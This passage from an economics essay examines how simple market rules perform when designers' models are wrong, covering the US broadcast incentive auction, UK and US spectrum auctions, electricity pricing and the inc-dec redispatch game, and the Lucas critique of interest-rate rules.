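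Congress first had to decide what a station owned. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*, illustrate the problem with an example of three stations in a line. Neighbours can't share a channel, so North and South use channel 4 and Central uses channel 3. Suppose mobile companies value channel 4 at $10 million, while North values its licence at $2 million, South at $3 million and Central at $7 million.

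If each station owns its current channel, the FCC needs both North and South, and either can hold out for more money. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which extends the second-price rule to many items, pays each seller the most it could have asked without losing the sale. North would get $7 million and South $8 million, for a total that is $5 million more than the channel is worth. The 2012 act instead gave each station the right to reach its audience on a channel chosen by the FCC. The FCC could then buy out Central and move the other two to channel 3. This alternative lowers the VCG payments to $4 million and $5 million, which the mobile companies can cover.

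The FCC could not run a VCG auction on the real problem. Almost 3,000 American and Canadian stations had to fit together under about 2.7 million interference constraints, and weeks of computing failed to find the best arrangement. An approximate solution would not have been good enough, because VCG prices are differences between very large totals. Milgrom and Segal point out that with 2,000 stations, a 1% error in one total shifts a price by 20 times the value of an average station. The law also kept bids confidential, so no station could have checked its price.

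### One falling offer per station

The FCC used a descending clock instead. Each station had a fixed score, and its offer was that score times a base price, which started at $900 and fell by at least 5% each round. Whenever its offer fell, a station could accept the new amount or leave the auction for good. A station that left kept its licence and went on broadcasting, perhaps on a different channel.

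Before cutting a station's offer, the software checked whether the station could fit on the air with the stations that had left the auction or never joined it. If the station could not fit, its offer froze. Once every station had left or had its offer frozen, those with frozen offers sold at those prices.

Suppose Central's score is 2 and the others' scores are 1. When the base price falls just below $3.5 million, Central's offer falls below $7 million, so it leaves the auction. North and South no longer fit, so they sell for $3.5 million each. The total is $7 million, compared with $9 million under VCG.

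As with a rising clock, honest bidding is obviously dominant, at least for an owner with one station who only has to decide whether to sell it. The owner only has to know that the offer will never rise and that they can leave each time it is cut, not how the FCC computes the offers. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lectures, calls the auction "very simple from the perspective of any one participant". SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, reports that the FCC's chairman, Tom Wheeler, said the process as a whole had "more moving parts than a Swiss watch".

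Milgrom and Segal justify this division of labour on the grounds that the auction depended on attracting hundreds of mostly small broadcasters, few of whom would hire consultants. The clock also protects winners' privacy, because a winner reveals only that it would accept its final offer. This lets the government avoid publishing windfalls like those that embarrassed New Zealand.

Instead of going off the air, a station in the main UHF band could accept a smaller payment to move to a less desirable VHF channel. Its best choice might depend on how the two offers would fall later, so it had no obviously dominant strategy in the real auction. In *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2023) nevertheless think the VHF options were worth the complexity. In their simulations, leaving out the VHF band raised payments by 20–30%, assuming that stations bid straightforwardly.

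### The scoring formula

The scores look like a technical detail, but they largely determine who sells and for how much. In the three-station example, changing only Central's score gives these results:

| Central's score | Stations that sell | Total payment | Value of the licences bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North and South | $14 million | $5 million |
| 2 | North and South | $7 million | $5 million |
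| 3 | Central | $9 million | $7 million |

With a score of 1, the payments exceed what mobile companies would pay. With a score of 3, South leaves before Central does, and the FCC buys the more valuable licence. Each station faces the same simple choice in all three cases. Milgrom and Segal show that no fixed set of scores guarantees an efficient outcome in this example.

In the real auction, a station's score was proportional to the square root of the product of its audience and the number of stations it might interfere with. A station with four times the audience and the same number of possible conflicts got twice the offer. Low offers encouraged stations with few conflicts to stay on the air, where they took up little room. Stations with small audiences also tended to have low values, so the FCC hoped to buy them cheaply.

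This second idea depends on a model of what stations are worth. Leyton-Brown and colleagues reported that equal offers would have raised payments by 36–54% in their simulations. Newman and colleagues later tried two models of station values. Under an earlier one, based on cash flows and station sales, dropping the reduction for small audiences raised payments by 39%. Under a new one, fitted to the bids that the FCC released two years after the auction, the reduction itself raised payments by 5%. (Both figures include the VHF band. Without it, the effects are 5% and 2%.)

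The newer model seems more accurate. It predicts that about 880 UHF stations would take part, while 930 did and the earlier model predicted about 1,400. This is only a modest test, since the researchers fitted the newer model to bids from the same auction. But whether the politically contentious reduction saves money depends on the model, so the FCC could not have known in advance if it would. Offering stations a simple choice did not protect the FCC from that error.

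### Software that may fail safely

The reverse auction had to check about 75,000 times whether a station still fitted, and no known method is sure to finish some of these checks in a reasonable time. The consultants built a custom program, SATFC, by having a computer search a huge space of possible algorithms. They trained it on more than a million problems from simulated auctions. With one minute per problem, it solved over 96% of new test problems, compared with about 80% for the best general-purpose program of the same kind.

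If a check ran out of time, the auction treated the station as not fitting and froze its offer. The FCC might then pay too much for that station, but the stations left on the air would still fit, and bidders would still do best by bidding honestly. The software was trained on problems built from modelled station values, so an error in the model could have made it slower on the real problems. That would have raised payments and taken more valuable stations off the air, but the remaining stations would still have had workable channels.

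When Leyton-Brown and colleagues replaced SATFC with a crude method that never rearranges stations it has already placed, the cost rose by 44–91% in a regional simulation and by 228–299% nationwide. Newman and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with the best off-the-shelf program, in a much larger set of simulations. They found that with that program, both payments and the value of the lost broadcasts could have been more than 20% higher.

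To compare the clock auction with VCG, the consultants had to shrink the problem to 202 stations around New York. In five simulations, the clock auction bought stations worth 5% more on average than the cheapest possible set, but paid 24% less than VCG. Each clock auction took about an hour and a half of computing time, while VCG took more than 90 days. These results favor the clock auction, but the simulations assume honest bidding and a separate owner for every station.

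### When the auction could stop

The FCC did not know how many channels to clear. It began with 21, the largest number that the participating stations made possible, and ran the reverse auction and then the forward auction. If mobile companies did not offer enough to pay the broadcasters and cover the FCC's expenses, the FCC reduced the target and continued both auctions.

| | First stage | Final stage |
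|---|---|---|
| Channels to clear | 21 | 14 |
| Cost of buying out stations | $86.4 billion | $10.05 billion |
| Revenue from mobile companies | $23.5 billion | $19.8 billion |

Clearing a third fewer channels cut the cost by almost 90%, because the extra channels left for television let many frozen offers start falling again. The auction met its stopping rule in the fourth stage, in January 2017, and left over $7 billion for the US Treasury. All but 175 stations stayed on the air.

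The stopping rule protected the FCC from a deficit, whatever it had assumed about supply or demand. In theory the target could have fallen to zero. But Newman and colleagues found that starting with too high a target raised average payments by 4–50% compared with a hypothetical auction that used the final target from the beginning. The increase depended on the model and on whether the auction included the VHF band. One reason for it is that a station that leaves the auction can't return. If it leaves under an ambitious target, it keeps its place on the air, even if a smaller target would have made room for a more valuable station. Newman and colleagues propose another simple procedure that does nearly as well as knowing the final target in advance.

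### Owners with several stations

The proof that honest bidding is safe assumes that each owner has one station to sell. Suppose four stations cover the same city, only two can stay on the air, and all have the same score. They are worth $2 million, $3 million, $5 million and $9 million. If all the bids are honest, the two most valuable stations leave the auction, and the other two sell for $5 million each. A company that owns both of the stations sold gains $5 million.

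If the company instead keeps its $3 million station out of the auction, there is room for only one more station on the air. The $9 million station leaves the auction, and the prices for the other two freeze at $9 million each. The company gains $7 million from selling one station. The FCC pays $18 million instead of $10 million, and viewers lose a $5 million station instead of a $3 million one.

In *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025) document that many companies did own several stations. Using estimated station values and simulated auctions, they find that such withholding raises payments to broadcasters by 13.5–42.4%. An earlier version of the paper gave a deliberately cautious range of 7.0–20.7%. These estimates come from a model, so they don't show how much of the $10 billion resulted from withholding.

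Milgrom and Segal acknowledge the problem and say it grew after they had largely finished the design, as investors bought several stations in the same markets. A rule that is safe for small owners can thus attract large owners who know how to exploit it. Adjusting the scores or the software would not remove the incentive. According to Newman and colleagues, Doraszelski and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the FCC could have reduced the harm by restricting which stations an owner of several could enter. The FCC would have had to check ownership, but the restriction would not have changed the choice facing an owner with one station.

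### Package bids and simpler clocks

Regulators who sell licences to a few large companies can't assume that each company wants only one licence. Many turned to the combinatorial clock auction, which the UK regulator, Ofcom, used for its 4G licences in 2013. Bidders name the packages they want as prices rise, then submit sealed bids for any further packages. A computer picks the combination of bids with the highest total and works out payments based on the VCG rule. A company no longer risks winning only part of what it needs, but it has to value many packages and trust a calculation it can't easily follow.

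VCG prices can also be very low when licences are worth more together. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* gives an example in which one bidder offers $10 for two items and loses to two others who want one each and bid $10 apiece. Both winners pay nothing, because the other bidders would gain nothing in total if either winner were absent. Combinatorial auctions usually adjust the prices so that the winners jointly pay at least the $10 that the loser offered. But the loser can then raise its offer to $18 to make its rivals pay more, and it pays nothing as long as it still loses.

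Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, find equilibria of the combinatorial clock auction in which bidders demand too much or too little, or drive up rivals' payments. The regulator therefore cannot safely assume honest bidding, even with VCG-style prices. The auction avoids the difficulty of selling licences one by one, but the regulator has to predict more complicated behaviour.

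Ofcom used a simpler clock auction for its 2025 sale of very high (millimetre-wave) frequencies. ISPreview's *Ofcom Reveal Initial Results of UK 5G Mobile Auction* (2025) describes 200 MHz lots with 15-year licences for 68 busy areas. Companies first bid for an amount of spectrum in each band. An assignment stage then determined which frequencies each company got, and companies could bid for particular positions.

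Ofcom's stated reasoning on the assignment stage is about information that companies have and the regulator lacks. Ofcom considered giving the winners time to agree among themselves on neighbouring frequencies, because companies that share radio equipment might save money that way. After assessing the evidence, it provisionally decided against a negotiation period but asked for more evidence. In Ofcom's *Enabling mmWave spectrum for new uses*, the mobile companies disagree about negotiation but all accept the proposed rules for the assignment stage.

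The three networks each won 800 MHz in one band and 1 GHz in the other, and each paid £13 million, according to Ofcom (2025). They had committed to a combined £39 million before the assignment stage, so choosing positions added nothing noticeable to what they paid. The even split could mean that the networks had similar needs or that each held back to keep prices down, as in the two-licence example, and the result alone doesn't show which.

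The FCC made a different choice for its 2026 sale of AWS-3 licences, which included frequencies left over after two winning bidders in an earlier auction defaulted. In its "clock-1" format, companies bid from the start for licences on specific frequencies, so they know exactly what they are buying. The FCC's *Auction 113 Technical Guide* (2025) explains that the clock rounds determine which licences each bidder wins, so the auction needs no separate assignment stage. The guide describes the format as very similar to that of a previous FCC auction, which presumably made it easier for experienced bidders to understand.

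Both clocks also help a regulator that does not know what the spectrum is worth, because prices rise only where demand exceeds supply. But a format can help the regulator in this way without being easy for bidders, and the two goals can conflict. Interchangeable lots let a company switch frequencies without bidding on each one, but the auction then needs a later stage to assign them. Selling specific licences avoids that stage, but a company that would accept any of several frequencies has to track all their prices.

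In the FCC's AWS-3 auction, seven of the 17 qualified bidders won 200 licences for a total of $3.57 billion (*Winning Bidders Announced for Auction 113*, 2026). Bidders state for each licence whether their demand is 0 or 1 at the current prices, according to the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026). This choice resembles the one broadcasters faced in the incentive auction, but it is easy only for a company that wants a single licence. A company building a regional network has to guess whether it will win the neighbouring licences, and may gain by giving some up early to keep down the prices of the others.

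## Electricity markets with simple prices

Wholesale electricity markets run a separate auction for every hour or half-hour of the next day. Generators offer amounts of power at stated prices, and the organiser accepts the cheapest offers until supply covers demand. In many of these auctions, the organiser finds the price that balances supply and demand, and every accepted buyer and seller trades at that uniform price (Cramton and Stoft, 2006, *Uniform-Price Auctions in Electricity Markets*). The rule is detail-free, because the organiser doesn't have to estimate what any plant costs to run.

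### One price for everyone, or each generator's own offer

Suppose buyers need 250 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a certain hour, three generators can supply 100 MWh each, and each offers its power at its running cost:

| Generator | Offer per MWh | Output | Payment at a uniform price of £70 | Payment if each gets its own offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20 | 100 MWh | £7,000 | £2,000 |
| B | £40 | 100 MWh | £7,000 | £4,000 |
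| C | £70 | 50 MWh | £3,500 | £3,500 |
| Total | | 250 MWh | £17,500 | £9,500 |

Paying each generator its own offer, a rule called pay-as-bid, would save buyers £8,000 if the offers stayed the same, but generators would change them. Under the uniform price, A does best to offer its cost as long as a more expensive plant sets the price, just as a bidder in a second-price auction does best to bid his value. Under pay-as-bid, an offer of £20 would only cover A's cost. A does better to slightly undercut the most expensive plant that buyers will need, so it has to forecast demand and its rivals' offers. If A and B both expect buyers to need C and offer £69, buyers pay £17,300 and save only £200.

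Wrong forecasts also waste fuel. Suppose A offers £69 and B offers £60, but demand turns out to be only 150 MWh. B then runs at full output and A at half, although A is cheaper to run. Producing the power costs £1,000 more than necessary.

In the theoretical benchmark in Evans and Green's (2004) slides for *Why Did British Electricity Prices Fall After 1998?*, generators expect the same revenue under both rules if they are risk-neutral and have no market power.

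The second condition often fails. In the example, buyers need C, so C could ask for far more than £70. Under the uniform price, a company that owned both A and C would gain £150 for every pound it added to C's offer, because A's output would earn more too. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Reforming Bulk Power Auctions* suggested that pay-as-bid might lower prices in markets with this problem. However, a company that expects C to sell at a high price can also raise A's offer.

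Britain tried something close to pay-as-bid. From 1990, generators in England and Wales sold power through a daily uniform-price auction called the Pool. In March 2001, the New Electricity Trading Arrangements replaced it. Generators and retailers signed their own contracts, and the system operator, which keeps the grid in balance, paid for last-minute changes at the prices generators had bid. The Cato Institute's *Electricity Markets* had predicted that paying generators their bids would not lower prices. Prices did fall, but the government had also made the largest generators sell some of their plants in the late 1990s.

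In a working paper with the same title as the slides, Evans and Green found that monthly data up to September 2002 supported two conflicting explanations. Either competition and spare capacity had brought prices down, or generators had been tacitly colluding and stopped shortly before the new rules took effect. In a later version with data up to March 2004, they compared actual prices with those from a model of competition between generators. The relationship between actual and modelled prices did not change when the new rules took effect, so they attributed the fall in prices to the sale of plants rather than to the rules. This is fairly good evidence against a large effect of the rules on short-term prices, but the reform changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of pay-as-bid.

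After wholesale prices in California soared in 2000, the California Power Exchange, which ran the day-ahead auction, asked a panel of four experts whether it should switch to pay-as-bid. The panel held hearings, reviewed existing studies and advised against the switch in *Pricing in the California Power Exchange Electricity Market* (Kahn, Cramton and colleagues, 2001). It called the hope of substantial relief "simply mistaken". It expected generators to change their bids immediately, and thought the switch would add inefficiencies, weaken competition from new plants and hold back new capacity. A newcomer with a single plant would need much the same forecasts as a company with fifty. The panel did not test these predictions, but they follow from the same logic as the three-generator example.

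Britain still pays participants in its balancing market what they bid. The energy department, DESNZ, considered paying some generators the general balancing price whenever it was higher than their own bid. In its *Review of electricity market arrangements (REMA)* (2025), it rejected this as complex and poor value, and preferred to bring in more competitors by requiring smaller plants and batteries to take part.

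### A bottleneck inside the zone

A uniform price causes a different problem when it covers too large an area. Under zonal pricing, one price applies across a whole zone, often a country, as if the power lines inside it had unlimited capacity. If the auction's schedule would overload a line, the system operator has to get some plants to produce less and others, beyond the bottleneck, to produce more. This correction is called redispatch.

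Suppose a northern and a southern region share one price, and the line between them can carry 100 MWh an hour. All 250 MWh of demand is in the south. The north has a hydro plant that can produce 100 MWh at £10 per MWh and an oil plant that can produce 100 MWh at £60 per MWh. A gas plant in the south can produce 200 MWh at £50 per MWh.

If all three offer their power at cost, the hydro plant sells 100 MWh, the gas plant sells 150 MWh, and the price is £50. The line is exactly full and the oil plant earns nothing. Now suppose the oil plant's owner offers its power at £5:

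| | Oil plant offers £60 | Oil plant offers £5 |
|---|---|---|
| Auction sales: hydro, oil, gas | 100, 0, 150 | 100, 100, 50 |
| Flow on the line under this schedule | 100 | 200 |
| Output after redispatch: hydro, oil, gas | 100, 0, 150 | 100, 0, 150 |
| Oil plant's profit | £0 | £3,900 |
| Operator's redispatch cost | £0 | £3,900 |

The operator has to cut northern output by 100 MWh, so it invites the northern plants to buy back power they have sold. The hydro plant would pay up to £10 per MWh, because that is what it saves by not running. The oil plant's owner bids £11 and wins. The owner has sold power at £50 per MWh and bought it back at £11 without burning any oil. The operator pays the gas plant £5,000 for the missing power, receives £1,100 from the oil plant, and charges consumers the £3,900 difference.

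Every plant ends up producing what it would have produced anyway. The oil plant's owner created the overload and then profited by relieving it. Traders call this the inc-dec game, because the plant increases its sales and then decreases them.

The game does not require market power. The price is £50 with or without the oil plant's low offer, and ten small owners could share the same profit. Hirth and Schlecht (2020), in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, trace the problem to combining a zonal auction with a local market for redispatch. Holmberg (2024), in *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*, agrees that a small producer can profit, but adds that producers with local market power can push the buyback price down and earn more. He cites Pavlovic and colleagues, who think the game would be much smaller in practice without such power.

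Under nodal pricing, the auction takes account of the line's capacity and sets a separate price at each node (a point where plants or consumers connect to the grid). The oil plant's low offer would then push the northern price down to £10 or less. The schedule would already fit within the line's capacity, so the plant would have to produce at a cost of £60 per MWh and would lose at least £5,000.

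### PJM and California

PJM, which originally covered Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, opened its market in 1997 with a single price for the whole area. When lines became congested, generators scheduled their plants in response to that price, regardless of what the network could carry. To keep the grid safe, the operator had to suspend the market and order plants to change their output. PJM introduced nodal prices in April 1998, after one year. At first it computed them from engineers' estimates of running costs, and in 1999 the federal regulator let most generators make their own offers.

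After liberalisation, California divided its market into two zones and used bids to manage congestion inside each, according to the Hertie School's *Study EU proposal on overloaded power lines would invite gaming*. The energy company Enron made the inc-dec game infamous there during the crisis of 2000–01. The game was not the only cause of the crisis, and the California State Auditor (2001) concluded that no single factor explained the failure of deregulation. But Holmberg reports that all liberalised US markets have since adopted nodal pricing, largely to limit the game.

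### What Europe pays for redispatch

Most European countries still have one zone each. In Holmberg's figures for 2022, redispatch and similar corrections cost €5.82 per MWh of demand in Germany, €2.45 in Spain and €2.30 in Poland, which each have a single price. They cost €0.29 in Sweden and €0.39 in Norway, which have several zones. But they also cost only €0.39 in France, which has a single zone, so the number of zones doesn't fully explain the differences.

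These sums include more than the cost of gaming, because the operator would have to correct the schedule even if everyone made honest offers. Holmberg collects some estimates of the cost of gaming alone. In 2011 the British regulator, Ofgem, estimated that gaming had added £19–36 million to redispatch costs at the congested boundary between Scotland and England, and that generators exploiting their market power there had added £106–115 million. In 2024 Bloomberg estimated that British wind farms overstating their output cost about £100 million a year. A wind farm that expects the operator to reduce its output can sell power it could never have produced, then buy that power back at a lower price and keep the difference.

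Redispatch costs can change quickly, as they did in Italy. Graf and colleagues estimate that during the 2020 lockdown they rose by 79% compared with previous years, even though day-ahead prices fell by 45%. By 2022 the annual cost had dropped from €1.47 billion to €63 million. The operator had installed new equipment at critical points, used existing lines more fully and improved its forecasts, and Italy had also redrawn its zones. With less congestion, generators had fewer chances to game redispatch, which reduced the cost further.

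Germany avoids buyback bids. Its operators reimburse redispatched generators for their extra costs or lost profits, as *Zonal vs. Nodal Pricing* (2024) explains. Under such a rule, the oil plant, having sold at £50 per MWh, would have to return the £60 per MWh it saves by not running, so it would lose money on the game. But the operator has to know that the cost is £60. If the owner could convince it that the cost was £30, the plant would keep £20 per MWh. The single price lets the designer run the auction without modelling the network, but the designer then has to estimate the costs of individual plants.

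Hirth and colleagues estimate that redispatch volumes would rise by 300–700% if Germany paid for redispatch according to bids rather than costs. Even with the cost-based rule, German redispatch costs rose from €1.3 billion in 2019 to €2.8 billion in 2024, according to *The Cost of Fairness in Electricity Markets* (Linnenbrink, 2026). Linnenbrink points out that German compensation also covers proven lost revenue, which may still leave room for strategic behaviour.

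### Why a better correction does not solve the problem

Linnenbrink proves a limit on how much better redispatch can improve a market with a single price. Any procedure that first gives all producers access to the same price and then corrects the schedule costs at least as much as a well-designed single-stage procedure that reaches the same final schedule. It costs strictly more when the final schedule is asymmetric between producers, as it usually is with a congested line. Producers who are unlikely to run in the end can always sell first and wait for a profitable correction. The theorem assumes that only producers know their own costs and that they can refuse to take part in the correction, so it doesn't apply when the regulator knows what each plant costs to run.

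In Linnenbrink's more detailed model, the extra money goes to the producers who benefit the network least, because they are in places with plenty of supply or tend to have high costs. In the example, the profit gives the oil plant's owner a reason to keep it open, or even to build another one in the north.

In most of the earlier cases, the error in the designer's model had a fixed size, and the designer happened to choose a rule that suffered from it. Here the participants make the error larger. In the example, ignoring the line does no harm if offers are honest. It becomes costly because the oil plant's owner knows about the line and changes its offer. *(Machine) Learning from the COVID-19 Lockdown about Electricity Market Performance* (2022) explains that in Italy, the amount of redispatch the operator needs from a plant depends on what its owner and others offered the day before. A designer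 can safely leave out many details, but not a constraint that the designer will later have to enforce and that participants can see and exploit in their offers before then.

Holmberg's general condition covers more than power lines. It applies whenever the operator must limit some kind of power and the day-ahead auction omits that limit. For instance, operators also need enough plants that stabilise the grid's voltage and frequency, which many wind and solar plants do poorly. Even the nodal auctions in the US do not normally account for voltage, so he thinks the game may still occur there in another form.

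Including the constraint does not have to make the auction harder for participants. In the US incentive auction, software checked for interference while each station saw only its own falling offer. Under nodal pricing, a generator likewise states its costs and receives the price at its node. Nodal prices are less transparent than a uniform price, however, because checking them requires a model of the network, while anyone can reproduce a uniform price from the list of offers.

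### Start-up costs and side payments

Operators also accept complexity because some power plants are expensive to start, so the cheapest plant can depend on how long it is needed. Suppose a gas plant costs £2,000 to start and £50 per MWh to run. The operator needs 40 MWh an hour, either from this plant or from a diesel plant that costs nothing to start and £90 per MWh to run. Diesel is cheaper for one hour (£3,600 compared with £4,000), but gas is cheaper for two (£6,000 compared with £7,200).

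If the gas plant's owner can submit only one price per MWh, the break-even price is £100 if the plant runs for one hour, £75 for two hours and £55 for ten. The owner must therefore guess how long the plant will run, much as generators under pay-as-bid must guess the clearing price, and a wrong guess may cause the wrong plant to be started.

US operators therefore accept multi-part offers, in which a generator states its start-up cost, running cost and minimum output separately. A computer then looks for the cheapest schedule over the whole day. If the gas plant runs for two hours and the price is £50, its revenue doesn't cover the cost of starting, so the operator adds a side payment of £2,000. European power exchanges instead let sellers tie several hours together in one all-or-nothing offer.

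Side payments give owners a chance to overstate their costs. If the gas plant's owner claimed a start-up cost of £3,100, the total would be £7,100, still less than diesel, so the operator would choose the plant and overpay by £1,100. Someone therefore has to check the claim, and outsiders can't work out the side payment from the published price of £50. Operators accept these problems because the start-up cost is real and the owner knows it. If the offer has no place for it, the owner will build a guess about it into the price.

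### Why governments keep one price

After gas prices soared in 2022, critics in Europe objected that a few gas plants were setting the price for all power, including power from much cheaper plants. The EU's 2024 reform nevertheless kept uniform-price auctions and did not change the zones. It promoted long-term contracts instead, especially two-way contracts for difference. Under these, the state tops up a producer's revenue when the market price is below an agreed level and collects the excess when it is above.

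An older EU rule creates the same problem at borders. Since 2019, EU law has required operators to offer at least 70% of cross-border capacity to the day-ahead market, with some exceptions. The threshold is easy to state and check. But when the grid can't carry that much, operators have to buy and sell power afterwards to reduce the flow. Holmberg thinks overstating capacity slightly does little harm, but overstating it by a lot can encourage the inc-dec game.

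Supporters of a single price usually appeal to fairness. Linnenbrink quotes Boris Rhein, premier of the German state of Hesse, as saying that it "offers equal opportunities to all citizens and businesses". However, consumers can pay equal prices even if generators receive different ones. In Singapore and some US markets, generators receive nodal prices and consumers pay an average. Without further rules, companies that both buy and sell could exploit the difference.

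Britain considered dividing its electricity market into zones and decided against it in July 2025. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) gave reasons that mostly concerned investors, though it also raised fairness. Contracts for difference would protect new wind farms from low local prices, but not from being unable to sell all their output in a crowded zone. Investors would have to forecast that risk for a market that did not yet exist and whose zone boundaries might move during a plant's lifetime. DESNZ expected them to demand higher returns as a result. It also estimated that the change would take seven years, even without delays.

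This argument is serious because the sums are large. If zonal pricing added half a percentage point to the return that investors require on £100 billion of plants, consumers would pay another £500 million a year, five times Bloomberg's estimate for the wind farms. But the case for one price depends largely on that extra return, which nobody can observe in advance.

On the opposing side, Octopus Energy, the UK's largest energy supplier, claimed that zonal pricing could cut bills by at least £3.7–5 billion a year, the Energy Institute reports. Octopus based the claim on modelling by the consultancy FTI and complained that the government had published no cost-benefit analysis of its alternative. FTI Consulting's *REMA one year on* (2026), an update that Octopus requested, still finds that zonal pricing would be highly beneficial and nodal pricing more so. Octopus has an interest in the outcome,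 and FTI notes that its results depend on its assumptions.

The government's alternative is to plan where companies build. DESNZ's *Reformed National Pricing (RNP)* (2026), published in April, combines a national map of future plants with faster construction of power lines and new network charges that vary by location. In an "early indicative analysis", DESNZ estimates the benefits of better siting at £10–20 billion over 2030–50. In the meantime, congestion may become more expensive to manage. It cost £1.34 billion in 2024–25, according to Argus Media's *UK unveils plans to cut power constraint costs* (2026), and may cost about £7 billion in 2030. DESNZ hopes that extra measures will save up to £1 billion of this, and that finishing three network projects a year early could save around £4 billion. The final map, originally due in late 2026, will not appear before autumn 2027.

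Some of these measures make location matter again without changing the wholesale price. The government has announced a trial of cheap or free power on windy days for consumers in congested parts of Scotland and the East of England. Octopus Energy told Parliament that such discounts imitate zonal pricing without delivering all its benefits. Annual network charges may discourage a company from building another plant behind a bottleneck. They are less useful for changing an existing plant's offers, because the line may be congested one hour and half empty the next.

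Britain's system operator has also warned that growing congestion raises the risk of companies positioning themselves to profit from it (Pollock 2026, *REMA Update*). One planned reform would require the output plans that generators send to the operator to match what they have sold. Freeths' *Reformed National Pricing Plan* lists this among the reforms likely to go ahead, with a final decision planned for the second half of 2026. The requirement would help the operator see what output to expect, but it would not stop the oil plant's owner in the example, who sells 100 MWh, truthfully reports a plan to produce 100 MWh, and waits for the operator to turn the plant down.

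## Interest-rate rules and the Lucas critique

A central bank moves a short-term interest rate to keep inflation low and output steady. In the 1960s and 1970s, economists used large statistical models to advise central banks. They estimated from past data how households and firms respond to prices, incomes and interest rates, simulated several policies in the model, and recommended the one that did best. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) argues that such comparisons are invalid, however well the model fits the past.

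The Lucas critique starts from the fact that people act on their expectations, which depend partly on the policy in force. Estimates from past data therefore describe behaviour under past policy. If the government adopts a new policy based on these estimates, people revise their expectations and change their behaviour, and the estimates no longer hold.

Lucas writes the economy's next state as F(y, x, θ, ε), where y is the current state, x is policy, θ is a list of numbers describing how people behave, and ε is a set of random shocks. The usual method estimates θ and holds it fixed while comparing policies. But if policy follows a rule with parameters λ, then θ depends on λ. Data generated under one rule can be used to estimate θ only under that rule, so the critique is about misspecification rather than sampling error.

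A good forecasting record doesn't show that a model can predict the effects of a policy nobody has tried. Lucas noticed that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them to match recent errors, which keeps short-term forecasts accurate even as behaviour drifts.

The resulting errors can be large. A firm that expects a tax credit for new equipment to end next year will hurry to buy this year. Lucas considered a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. He roughly calculated that it would stimulate investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard estimate, because that estimate treated the credit as permanent. He thought a more realistic account of delays would lower the figure somewhat.

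### A policy that undoes its own forecast

Suppose that output, measured from its normal level, equals inflation minus the inflation people expected. The central bank wants zero inflation and output k above normal, so its loss is (output − k)² + inflation². In the past, inflation has varied randomly around an average of zero and people have expected zero, so output has risen exactly one for one with inflation.

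A bank that takes expectations as fixed at zero believes that an inflation rate of π will cost it (π − k)² + π². It chooses π = k/2 and predicts a loss of k²/2. Once people come to expect that rate, output falls back to normal and the loss is k² + k²/4, or 1.25k². Zero inflation would have cost k². With k = 2, the figures are:

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
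| What the bank predicts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| What happens once people expect the policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Where repeated re-estimation leads | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The last row describes a bank that notices its mistake and updates its model. People now expect inflation of k/2, and if the bank takes that expectation as fixed, its best choice is 3k/4. When they expect 3k/4, it chooses 7k/8, and so on towards k. At k, the bank has no further reason to raise inflation, but its loss is 2k², twice the loss from zero inflation. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this kind of problem in 1977.

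"Set inflation to k/2" is a one-parameter rule that anyone can read and check. Its simplicity does not protect the bank, because people will still adjust their expectations, and they will do so sooner if the bank announces the rule. "Set inflation to zero" is equally simple, but to see that it is better, the bank has to let expectations vary with the policy when it compares the two. Output is then normal at any steady rate of inflation, so inflation only adds to the loss. The bank must also commit to zero, because once people expect zero, k/2 looks attractive again.

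Lucas's own version explains why unexpected inflation raises output. A producer sees the price of his good rise but can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. He attributes a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of any surprise to demand for his good, where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of unexpected changes in the general price level. If the two variances are equal, the share is one half. If erratic policy then triples σ², the share falls to one quarter, and a given surprise raises output only half as much. A central bank's erratic policy can therefore weaken the relation it is trying to exploit, as well as shift it.

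### Why Lucas wanted rules

Lucas concluded that governments should follow stable, publicly understood rules because economists can predict how people will respond to a policy only if both understand it in the same way. He wrote that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses must take them "into their confidence". His tax-credit calculation likewise assumed a fixed and fairly simple rule that firms knew. He didn't claim that rules produce better results, and he saw no theoretical reason why an official with discretion could not do better.

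On this view, transparency makes the designer's model more accurate if people believe the bank will keep to its rule. This is an advantage of simple rules, since people are more likely to understand them, but it doesn't help the bank choose between k/2 and zero.

John Taylor proposed the best-known interest-rate rule in 1993. As Taylor (2013), in *Swings and the Rules-Discretion Balance*, states it:

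interest rate = 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap + 1

The output gap is the percentage by which output is above its normal level, and it is negative when output is below normal. With inflation at 1.5% and output 5% below normal, the rule prescribes a rate of 0.75%. When inflation rises by one point, the rate rises by one and a half points, so borrowing becomes more expensive after adjusting for inflation, and spending slows. If the rate rose by less than one point, higher inflation would make borrowing cheaper after the same adjustment. Taylor doesn't think a central bank has to follow the formula mechanically.

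*Historical Performance of Rule Like Monetary Policy* (2023) cites an argument by Michael Woodford that the best policy should also respond to variables that the rule ignores, such as past interest rates, because the bank can then stabilise the economy by influencing what people expect. How much this helps depends on how people form expectations, and economists disagree about that.

### Rules tuned in one model and run in another

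We can test how much such disagreements matter by choosing the best rule for one model of the economy and running it in another. Levin, Wieland and Williams did this with four models of the US economy in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (1999). All four models assume rational expectations, meaning that people forecast with the correct model and know the bank's rule. Expectations therefore change with the rule, as Lucas demanded.

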